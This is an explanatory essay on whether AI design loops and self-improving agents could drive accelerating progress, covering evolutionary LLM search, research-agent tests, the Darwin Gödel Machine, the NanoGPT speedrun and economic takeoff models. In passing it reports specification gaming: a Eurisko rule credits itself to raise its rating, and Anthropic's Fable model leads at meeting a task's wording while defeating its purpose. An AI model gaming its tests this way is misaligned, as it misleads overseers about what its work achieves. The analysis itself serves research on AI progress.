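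Evolution did better than prompting alone in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), an experiment on programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone gained little after the early proposals, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. However, the methods may have used different numbers of tokens.

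A baseline that samples from a language model also draws on the human-written code that model was trained on. When such a baseline matches an evolutionary loop, the comparison shows that the evolutionary machinery adds little, but measuring how much the language model adds requires a baseline without one.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares a language model's designs with those from random sampling and from a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates without a language model. The codes protect quantum computers from errors, and one measure of them is how many protected quantum bits they hold, added up over eight grid sizes. Random sampling reached 299 on this measure, the language model 704, and the genetic algorithm 1,037. The genetic algorithm used 14,000 evaluations and the language model used 213,000. However, the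 language-model loop was also trying to improve protection against errors, on which the genetic algorithm had no feedback. The language model clearly beat random sampling, but it is unknown whether it would beat a well-built blind search with the same goal.

A new record can also come from the starting program rather than the search loop. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records from a loop that cost $27.72. The simple starting program had already beaten all ten old records before the language model proposed any change. Across the ten problems, the total of the circles' radii rose by about 2.59 over the old records, and the loop contributed at most 0.59 of that. The old records were evidently weak, so comparing the loop's results with the starting program's is more informative than comparing them with the old records.

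### Predicting a result before the test

A designer with a good model of a problem should be able to predict roughly how well a design will work before testing it, whereas a blind search has no basis for predicting this. Prediction is therefore a more direct test of insight than the final score, which may reflect only how many designs were tried.

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a loop in which a language model had to follow the scientific method. For each new program, the model wrote a hypothesis and a predicted range for the score, then wrote the code, saw the result and explained any difference from its prediction. The task was to find short patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. The loop produced a program that scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. The program was also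 11 times as fast as STREME.

Smith then tested whether the scientific method was responsible for the result. He ran ten versions of the loop, most with some part of the method removed, ten times each. His baseline was the best of 15 independent attempts by the same language model, which would score about 0.846 on his test set. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat it. The full scientific procedure averaged 0.803 and used seven to eight times as many tokens as the baseline.

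The predictions were poor. In the versions that required them, the actual score fell inside the predicted range 32% to 61% of the time, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. Accuracy did not improve as a run went on, although the model had access to its earlier predictions and results. Removing the prediction step did not make the results worse.

A hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how wide the predicted ranges were, since a wide enough range would always contain the result. A stricter test would compare the model's forecasts with a trivial one, such as "the next program will score the same as the last". But the optimistic errors and the lack of learning suggest that the written hypotheses weren't guiding the search.

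One version clearly beat the baseline, with its best programs averaging 0.891. Its prompt contained only the problem, the rules for testing, a starting program and the last attempt, so working from a previous attempt did help on the scores available to the loop. The gain disappeared on DNA data that the loop had not used, where this version's best program scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. In one run of another version, the score on new data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while the score available to the loop kept rising.

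Smith concludes that language-model agents sample and recombine what they learned in training and do not reason beyond it. One researcher's work with one model on one task is too little evidence for such a general conclusion. The result does show that text resembling scientific reasoning is weak evidence of insight, because removing the reasoning in this case left the results as good or better.

### Judging what to do next

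Much of research consists of decisions with no score to predict, such as which experiment is worth running, whether a disappointing result is final, and when to start again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of the smallest such decision, the next step in an investigation. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction while working on open-ended problems with Claude, its AI model. It gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

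Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The rise is evidence of improvement, since both models faced the same moments. But Anthropic had chosen moments at which the researchers had done badly, so the 64% does not show that the model has better judgement than they do. Anthropic itself says the comparison isn't like for like. It reports in a footnote that the models won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported the 51% and 64% but left out the footnote's result.

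If the 20% also holds for Mythos Preview, the two results together imply that researchers would have to go wrong at about 68% of such moments for the model to win half of all comparisons. Nobody has published how often they do. A better test would draw moments at random and use judges who don't know which suggestion came from a person. It would also carry out both suggestions, because the judge in Anthropic's test could see the result of the researcher's choice but had to predict the result of the model's.

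Anthropic also reports an experiment in which AI agents planned a whole project on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, so the budgets were not equal. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

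In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without a scoring rule. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model can handle. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access for each question. It could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. For each question, an author from the original paper graded the agent's paper.

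Both authors rejected the work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, so a shortage of ideas wasn't the main problem.

The agents were bad at deciding what their results meant. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data from a model's internal signals, saw them fail, and concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the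 $3,000 unspent.

The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work and had their own answers to compare it with. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way in a repeat of one question. The study also lacks a human baseline, since the original authors had months and nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days. The rejections therefore show that these agents fell short of a good conference paper, but not how far they fell short of a person with the same budget.

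Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer able to recognise good research could be used to train better research agents. It could also be the evaluator in a design loop that produces many papers and keeps the best, so the proposer would need much less judgement of its own. Nobody knows yet whether current AI reviewers are good enough. In this experiment the agents' own reviewers rejected every draft, but every draft was bad, so we can't tell whether they would have rejected good work too.

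### Does a takeoff need insight?

None of these tests measures whether a loop speeds itself up. A loop that makes random edits to its own testing code might need 1,000 tests to find a change that makes testing 10% faster. If finding the next such change takes 1,050 tests, the second round takes about 4.5% less time than the first, and the loop has accelerated without any insight. If it takes 1,200 tests, the second round takes about 9% more time, and the loop slows down.

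If a brilliant designer does the same job with only 10 tests in the first round and 12 in the second, she slows down in the same proportion as the blind loop did. Her insight makes every round a hundred times shorter, but it doesn't change whether each round is shorter than the one before. To change that, insight would have to affect frontier hardening, which is how quickly improvements get harder to find.

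Anthropic argues that AI research could accelerate for some time even if AI's judgement does not improve. It says ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. People could keep choosing directions while AI systems did the rest. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improvement against a fixed score. If it is mostly the latter, their agents' failures matter less for the speed of AI progress than they seem to.

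Plain search runs out of gains in a fixed search space. In Sander's circle-packing loop, the first $5 raised the total score by 0.57 and the next $23 raised it by 0.02. Doubling the speed of such a loop would only make it reach its limit sooner. More progress would need a different space, like the one Gideoni and colleagues wrote for their bound, or the single-armed designs for the ST5 antenna.

A loop could also search blindly among search spaces. But judging a new space requires running a whole search inside it, and informed guesses save the most compute when each test uses a lot of it. This is the strongest reason to think that insight matters to the takeoff threshold. Without insight, a loop might accelerate until it had used up the easy gains in its current space, then stall until people supplied a new one.

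Outsiders can also check whether a system has found a better search space, because a better space improves even simple independent sampling, whereas a better search procedure helps only the loop that uses it. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote their problem, independent sampling improved as much as the elaborate loop did. If an AI system proposed a reformulation, and independent sampling in the new space then beat the best result anyone had found in the old one, the system would have done the part of the work that people still do in the experiments above. To keep a takeoff going, it would have to do this again each time the gains ran out, quickly enough to keep progress from stalling.

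## When a design loop improves the system that runs it

Most design loops improve a product that plays no part in the next round of searching, such as an antenna or a way of packing circles. The search that produced the ST5 antenna, for example, did not improve the search program.

A loop can instead improve its own tools, meaning the code, prompts and tests that surround the proposer. If the home baker learns to bake six loaves each Saturday instead of three, she will find later improvements to her recipe sooner. A loop can also improve the proposing model, usually by improving how its successor is trained. Only improvements to the tools or the model directly improve the loop itself. A better product might earn money that buys more computers, but that is growth in outside inputs.

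### Loops that rewrite their own tools

Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built a program called Eurisko that worked with rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Eurisko stored these rules in the same form as the subjects it studied, so it could apply the rules to each other and create new ones. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a national tournament of a spaceship war game, and it won again the next year after the game's rules changed. Lenat had sorted its results by hand between runs, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the victory.

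One of Eurisko's rules earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful rules. This was the same kind of failure as when digital organisms evaded Ofria's test, except that it affected the part of the program meant to improve the program. Lenat dealt with such problems himself, but Eurisko's improvements to its rules eventually stopped leading to further ones. He concluded that the program lacked general knowledge about the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand. Most of what is known about Eurisko comes from Lenat's own accounts, so it is hard to say how much of its progress was due to him.

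In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for nearly all real changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then picks another parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.

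After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, but the agents improved how they used it, for example by replacing individual lines instead of whole files, and by making several attempts and choosing the best.

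Some of the apparent gain was luck. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks the loop used to choose agents, but only 30.7% on the full set. The SWE-bench figures also come from tasks the loop used for selection. But much of the improvement carried over to conditions the loop had never used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model.

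To test whether the feedback mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification, so improved agents were never used to make further modifications. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at modifying agents. Another version, which had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, also did worse because one bad change made all later changes harder. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a loop that kept only the current best agent would have discarded both.

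The full system continued to improve for longer than the version without feedback, but that isn't evidence that its improvement sped up. A run took about two weeks, and the agents could not change the language model, the tests or the rules for choosing parents.

The design assumes that an agent with a higher score on programming tasks will produce better successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), instead rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, because its developers found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to this. This measure is closer to what matters for a takeoff, since an agent could be excellent at programming and still produce poor successors. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications. Even so,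 a loop that changes only the tools around a fixed model is probably limited by that model's abilities.

### Loops that improve the training of models

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up a kernel used in training Gemini by 23%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy calculation on a chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) counts this among the cases where AI agents have improved on well-studied code. Gemini models generate AlphaEvolve's proposals, so this was a feedback loop in which Gemini made later versions of itself cheaper to train.

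The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. A 23% increase in speed saves about 19% of the kernel's running time, so the kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of the training time. Even eliminating that time entirely would have saved only 5%. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and at that pace ordinary research gains 1% every three or four days. AlphaEvolve has made other improvements, including a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. But none of these figures measure whether the next Gemini was any better at finding improvements.

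In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let an AI agent experiment with the training of a small language model, similar in size to the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. Each training run took about five minutes on one processor. As Cunningham and Shetty recount, the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%. Karpathy had tuned this code himself without finding these changes, though he said the work was not "novel, ground-breaking" research. Most of the changes adjusted existing settings. A few only changed the random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices, and any gain from those was likely luck.

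Karpathy's loop was still improving a product, the small model it trained, while the agent ran on a much larger one. The loop could improve its own agent only if the same changes also helped to train large models. Changes developed on small models sometimes do. Muon, a method for updating a network's weights during training, began as a human contribution to a contest for training a small model quickly, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. But most of the agent's changes were fine adjustments to one small model, and there's less reason to expect those to help with large ones.

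### Holding the task fixed and changing the improver

The most direct way to look for feedback is to give successive generations of AI the same code to improve on the same budget, and see whether later generations improve it more. If the task or budget also changes, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the AI.

Anthropic has a task that partly meets this description. Anthropic gives each model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

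That is a very large increase in under a year, but code that a person can speed up fourfold in a working day has plenty of waste in it. Experts have already spent years working on the training code at a leading laboratory. The task also doesn't measure whether the gains would help produce a better improver. The small model in the task never becomes a Claude model, so training it 52 times faster doesn't change the AI that attempts the task next.

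The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon, starts from much better code. Contributors compete to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight processors. In April, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors. Together, these records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of them credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR classed none of the four as a deep idea, although one agent discovered that a setting had not been taking effect in the compiled code for months.

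Four records are too few to compare agents with people, and nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them or how much people steered the agents. In July, METR (2026) avoided these problems by running agents itself. It started six models from record 78, whose training run took about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on model use and experiments over five days. It then reran their solutions many times because training times vary by chance.

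GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The newer models were therefore better at improving code, even code that people had already optimised heavily. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and judged that about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's would be worth merging. He described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" and rejected some changes as brittle, such as one that froze part of the network just before it reached the target.

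To compare agents with people, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain. On that basis, the horizons ranged from zero for the two oldest models to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. This implies that Opus 4.8 gained about 1.3% with its first $3,300 and only about 0.2 percentage points more with the rest of its budget.

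These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if a 1% gain cost people $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR's setup was also inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. The retested speed gains are therefore better evidence of a change between generations than the horizons.

METR also found that the human hours needed for a 1% gain stayed roughly level as contributors cut the training time from 3 minutes to 1.5. Frontier hardening therefore seems to have been close to zero over that range, which is surprising because people normally expect later gains to take more work. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the hour estimates are rough.

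Results were similar on an image-recognition version of the speedrun. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the best existing solution and had to start from an older one. Most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule. Anthropic's later model Fable went further by changing the network and how the code used the processor. Fable also led at specification gaming, or meeting the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. A model that is better at improving systems may also be better at exploiting the tests, so the tests need to become stricter as models improve.

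Newer models may also have been trained on the answers. The speedrun's records are public, so a model trained after a record was set can reproduce the method from its training data. When METR started agents from a much earlier record, it found that they had already learned some later improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on the speedrun. A private task would solve this problem, but outsiders couldn't check it.

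The budget is also hard to hold fixed. The company Prime Intellect ran many models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. All started from 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 steps in 1.1 days and Kimi K2.7 reached 3,240 in 1.6 days, but they used different agent software. A six-step difference could come from the software or the running time as easily as from the model.

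Most AI research still involves people, so a test of agents working alone can miss much of the effect. A pilot published in METR's *Research Notes* in November 2026 randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which gives a trained model further training. Random assignment matters because the people who choose the newest model may also be the best programmers.

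None of these tests covers the whole loop. To test all of it, a laboratory could have a model improve the recipe for training its successor, then train two successors with equal computing power, one with the improved recipe and one with the old. Both would then get the same new improvement task and the same budget. If the successor trained with the improved recipe did better, the difference would measure how much the original model's work had helped to produce a better improver. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the feedback was getting stronger. Each comparison would be expensive because it needs two full training runs, but a laboratory could try it first with smaller models.

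### Why a loop can surge and then stop

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show how a growth spurt stalls. Suppose that training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up. If *A*₁ is the efficiency of one process, *A*₂ the efficiency of the other and *A* the overall efficiency, then

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If two processes cost $1 million each, halving the cost of one cuts the total from $2 million to $1.5 million, a reduction of a quarter. Removing that cost entirely still leaves $1 million, so overall efficiency can at most double, however good AI becomes at improving that one process.

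The spurt is larger when AI can improve the more expensive process. In the following invented example, the process that AI can improve costs $9 million and the one it can't costs $1 million. AI halves the cost of the process it can improve in every round. The first round takes 12 months, and later rounds speed up in proportion to the system's overall efficiency.

| Round | Length in months | Total cost at the end, in millions | Growth in overall efficiency, as a yearly rate |
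|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | $5.50 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 6.6 | $3.25 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 3.9 | $2.13 | 3.7 times |
| 4 | 2.6 | $1.56 | 4.3 times |
| 5 | 1.9 | $1.28 | 3.6 times |
| 6 | 1.5 | $1.14 | 2.5 times |
| 7 | 1.4 | $1.07 | 1.7 times |

For about two years, this looks like the start of a takeoff. Growth speeds up from round to round with no additional staff or computing power, so it meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration. Growth then slows because little of the cost of AI's own part remains to be removed, even though AI is halving that cost faster than ever. Total efficiency can never rise more than tenfold.

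In round 3, the yearly rate alone would give no warning of this, but the breakdown of costs would show that the part AI could improve had fallen from 90% of the total to about 53% by the end of the round. A laboratory could therefore get an early sign of a stall by tracking what share of its remaining cost is for work that AI is good at improving.

A loop can also stall because a process has little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency, so it can only get twice as fast. Other parts of AI research have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may still be able to improve a lot. Kernels are among the easiest things to improve automatically, since a program can time them in seconds. New network designs are much slower to test, because a design that works in a small model may fail in a large one.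 If the work that is quick to test also tends to have less room for improvement, extrapolating from early gains from automation will overestimate later ones.

### Improvements within an agent's reach

Cunningham and Shetty offer another explanation for a stall, in which the agent runs out of the ideas it is able to find. They compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while an agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

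λe^(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub>).

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

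Suppose the tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 30. One run that picks 90% of those gets 27. A second run of the same length picks 90% of the remaining 3, which adds fewer than three apples. People who pick a fifth of whatever is left each month have only 20 apples after the first month but 36 after the second, which is more than the agent can ever get. Doubling the spending on such an agent therefore adds much less than hiring a second researcher would.

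Opus 4.8's run on NanoGPT fits this pattern, since most of its gain came in the first third of its budget. Cunningham and Shetty's estimate of how far agents could get as of March 2026 is very loose, at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

In the apple-picking model, each new AI produces a jump, after which progress returns to the human rate until a more capable agent arrives. Most economic models of AI research instead predict that a better AI permanently raises the rate of progress, because they treat AI as a multiplier on human effort or as a supply of additional researchers. Watching whether agents keep making progress between model releases could in principle distinguish these predictions, but Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smooth because companies release models so often and people's discoveries create new openings for agents.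 The apple-picking model leaves out these new openings, which would shorten the stalls in agents' progress. It also leaves out the help that AI gives people, which may currently matter more than what agents do alone.

The loop closes if picking apples makes the agent taller. Cunningham and Shetty assume that each generation picks every apple within its reach, and that the number it picks determines how high the next generation can reach. With human work held fixed, progress sustains itself if β*f*(λ) is greater than 1, where β is the extra height gained per apple and *f*(λ) is the density of apples just above the current reach. If the product is 0.5, each gain in reach is half the one before, as in Chalmers's shrinking series, and the agent stops growing. If it is 1.5, an extra 10 centimetres of reach leads to another 15, then 22.5.

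The density of easy improvements can vary up the tree, so an agent might grow rapidly through a dense stretch and then stop at a bare one. The bare stretch could also come first, and then years of small gains from AI would be weak evidence of what would happen once agents could reach the next dense stretch. I don't know of any measurement of this density for AI research. The tests on NanoGPT show that newer models reach higher, but they don't measure how much each additional improvement raises the next model's reach.

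### Narrow and broad capabilities

A loop can also accelerate without making AI much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. A model that became extremely good at speeding up training code could help produce a successor that was even better at it, without either becoming much better at running a business or treating patients.

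They think this is plausible because computers can check some kinds of work much more easily than others. A laboratory can time a million versions of a training program and reward the fastest, but it can't run a million versions of a company to find the best strategy. They expect a narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, where checking is also easy.

More efficient training makes every kind of model cheaper to build, so narrow progress might later raise broad capabilities too, unless they depend on something efficiency can't supply, such as data about work that is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities changes over time. If each gain in efficiency adds less to broad capabilities than the one before, algorithmic progress can keep accelerating while broad capabilities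 grow steadily or even slow down.

The distinction affects which signs to look for. Economic statistics could look normal while the narrow loop was already accelerating. A jump on a task like Anthropic's could come from skill at speeding up code that doesn't extend to the rest of AI research. If that research depends heavily on the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked, skill at optimising code won't be enough to keep the loop going.

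## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Each improvement in AI adds AI labour to later research, but it also makes that research harder by using up one of the easier discoveries. Progress keeps accelerating only if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty. Economists had an equation for this balance long before AI could do research.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which the speed of technological progress depends on how much research people are doing and how much they have already discovered. Applied to AI, it is

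d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to parallel effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52%.

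The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearest in the growth rate, which is the speed of improvement divided by *A*:

growth rate = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

With a fixed workforce and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29%. Steady growth therefore needs a growing workforce. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is true of industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

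AI changes this because better algorithms also supply more labour. Ord explains how recent models include the effect. Suppose that AI does all the research and that a fixed amount of computing power, *C*, runs the AI researchers. If they become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β),

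growth rate = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

A rise in *A* now pushes the growth rate up through λ and down through β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller.

For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, a rise of about 7%. The growth rate doubles only after ten doublings of *A*, a gain of about a thousandfold. If efficiency were tripling every year at the start, those ten doublings would take about four and a half years, and *A* would become infinite in the model after about nine. If the two values were swapped, the growth rate would fall by about 7% with each doubling. An observer would struggle to distinguish these two cases after one or two doublings.

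Neither δ nor *C* appears in the condition. Doubling computing power would immediately speed up research by 52%, but it would not change whether the growth rate then rose or fell.

The derivation also assumes that AI does all the work. If people and AI are interchangeable and AI supplies a share *s* of the labour, a 1% rise in *A* raises total labour by only *s*%, and the condition becomes *s*λ > β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, AI would have to supply more than five sixths of all research labour before growth began to accelerate.

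### Three versions of the same condition

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson state the condition with a single number, *r*, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). *r* is the number of times AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. In their example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. The same hardware can then run two such researchers.

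If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. At the break-even point, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before, which corresponds to *r* = 1.

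In Jones's equation, *r* equals λ/β. Suppose research labour grows at a steady rate *g*<sub>L</sub> and efficiency at a steady rate *g*<sub>A</sub>. For *g*<sub>A</sub> to stay constant, the boost from extra labour, λ*g*<sub>L</sub>, must cancel the drag from harder ideas, β*g*<sub>A</sub>. Therefore *g*<sub>A</sub>/*g*<sub>L</sub> = λ/β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research labour.

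Cunningham and colleagues use the total elasticity, which is the percentage by which d*A*/d*t* rises when *A* rises by 1%, counting every way *A* affects d*A*/d*t*. The direct effect contributes 1 − β. The effect through AI labour contributes λ, because 1% more efficiency supplies 1% more labour, which raises d*A*/d*t* by λ%. The total is 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a recursive reproduction number, χ*a*/σ, where *a* is the potential gain in research productivity from better AI, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is frontier hardening. Gains amplify from cycle to cycle if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1, much as an epidemic grows or shrinks depending on how many people each infected person infects.

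Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so let *x* = ln *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then δ*C*^λ × e^(−β*x*) × e^(λ*x*). The first exponential describes how research gets harder, so σ = β. The second describes the feedback, so χ*a* = λ. The reproduction number is therefore λ/β, the same as *r*, assuming that none of the potential gain is lost. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the number is 1.2, but it would fall to 0.6 if half the gain were lost because people had no time to check the AI's work.

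| Measure | Value in this simple case | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*, from Eth and Davidson | λ/β | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Total elasticity, from Cunningham and colleagues | 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Recursive reproduction number, from Burtsev | λ/β | 1.2 | 0.83 |

All three measures have a threshold of 1, but their values are not interchangeable. Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the total elasticity. An exponent of 1.2 corresponds to λ/β = 1.25 if λ = 1 and β = 0.8, but to λ/β = 3 if λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Burtsev also uses *r*, but for the baseline speed of research, which does not affect the threshold in his model. Published values of *r* can therefore be compared only if they use the same definition.

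### Laboratories that share improvements

AI laboratories learn from each other through published research, shared software and employees who change jobs. Burtsev shows that this learning can push a group of laboratories over the threshold even if each one is below it.

Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8. If they work in isolation, a gain of 10 units leads to a further 8, then 6.4, and the effect dies away. Now suppose each also gets 0.3 units from every unit the other gains. If both start with a gain of 10, each then gains 11 units, 8 from its own work and 3 from the other's. Each gains 12.1 in the next round, so the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1.

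When laboratories differ, Burtsev uses a matrix in which each entry is the gain that one laboratory's improvement produces at another, divided by the frontier hardening at the receiving laboratory. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number for the whole group.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories exchange improvements freely. In another, three laboratories keep most improvements to themselves, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. The open group puts in 20% less research effort but takes 2.8 years to get from the level he assigns to artificial general intelligence to the level he assigns to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years for the closed group. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data, so these times aren't forecasts.

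A laboratory that measures only its own feedback could therefore miss a takeoff. Every laboratory could accurately report feedback below 1 while the industry as a whole was above 1. Checking this would require estimating how much each laboratory gains from the others, which Burtsev lists among the quantities researchers still need to measure.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the human effort behind it. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, *r* is 1.5. Forethought collected such estimates from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field to represent effort.

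| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are imprecise. The range for image recognition, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this field could be on either side of the threshold. The range would be wider if the number of researchers were a poor measure of effort, for example because the average researcher had become more or less skilled.

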